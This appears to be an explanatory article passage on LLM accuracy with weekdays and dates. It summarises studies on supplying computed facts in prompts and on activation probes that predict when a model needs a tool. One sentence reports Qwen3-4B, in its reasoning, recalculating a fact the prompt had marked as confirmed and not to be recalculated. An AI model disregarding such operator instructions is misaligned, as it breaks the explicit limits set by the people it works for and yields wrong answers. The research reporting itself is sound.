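If the program supplies the weekdays, it should include one for every date in the task, because a model given only today's weekday still has to count to the others. Leaving out everything else may also help. In one of Han and Liu's tests, Qwen3-32B had to say how the sign of a day related to the four signs in a person's BaZi chart. Answering directly, it got 1% right when the prompt listed all the relations in the chart and 92% right when the prompt gave only the ones in question. Han and Liu did not try this with weekdays, but the models copied a single supplied weekday perfectly.

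Reasoning can undo the benefit of supplying facts in the prompt. On a question that depended on a date's sexagenary day, Qwen3-4B got 98% right from supplied facts when it answered directly, but 67% when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it recalculated a fact that the prompt had marked as confirmed by code and not to be recalculated. Larger models were less prone to this, and the three Claude models got at least 95% right in every category when they had the facts. Han and Liu recommend checking the final answer against the supplied facts. For weekdays, a program can find each date in the reply that has a weekday beside it and use the date function to check that they match.

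The alternative is to let the model decide when to call the function. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) studies such decisions with 18 kinds of task, one of which concerns dates. For the date tasks, the model has functions that add days to a date, count the days between two dates, and return a weekday. One easy task is to count the days from 3 to 18 January. The hard tasks include finding the weekday of a date, such as 15 August 2027 (a Sunday).

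The paper gives no separate results for dates. Averaged over six models and all 18 kinds of task, accuracy without tools was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. Weekdays are probably easier than the hard-task average suggests, because the hard tasks include questions about invented places and events that no model could answer. Qwen3-14B got 15.2% of the hard tasks right, but it correctly named 57% of the weekdays in Han and Liu's test.

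Sun and colleagues also sort the tasks by what the model must judge about itself. They group dates with tracing computer code, under "Can I execute this reliably?", rather than with historical facts, under "Do I know this?" This assumes the model will calculate the weekday. If it recalls weekdays instead, "Do I know this?" is the relevant question, and the model needs the function less for a famous date in 1941 than for an ordinary date in 2027.

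Their main result is that a model's activations, before it starts to answer, predict fairly well whether it needs a tool. They had each model try every training task without tools, recorded which ones it failed, and fitted a probe to predict those failures from the activations. Given one new task the model would fail and one it would get right, the probe gave the failure the higher score 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

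Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly rely on superficial signs of difficulty. If weekday questions appear only among the hard date tasks, for instance, the probe could be responding just to the words "day of the week". The labels are also imperfect, because a model that guesses will get about one weekday in seven right, and those tasks will be labeled as needing no tool. Testing the probe on weekday questions alone would be more informative. If it could identify the dates that a model was about to get wrong, a program could use it to warn that a date lay outside the model's coverage.

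The researchers used the probe to choose each reply's opening sentence, stating either that the model could answer directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by about 38% on average (48% in the paper's first version) and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking models to use tools sparingly worked less well. For Qwen3-4B, that request lowered accuracy more than twice as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones.

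Savings like these matter for web searches that cost money. But a date function runs on the same computer in a fraction of a second, and a wrong weekday can cause a missed appointment, so a scheduling assistant should call the function for every date.
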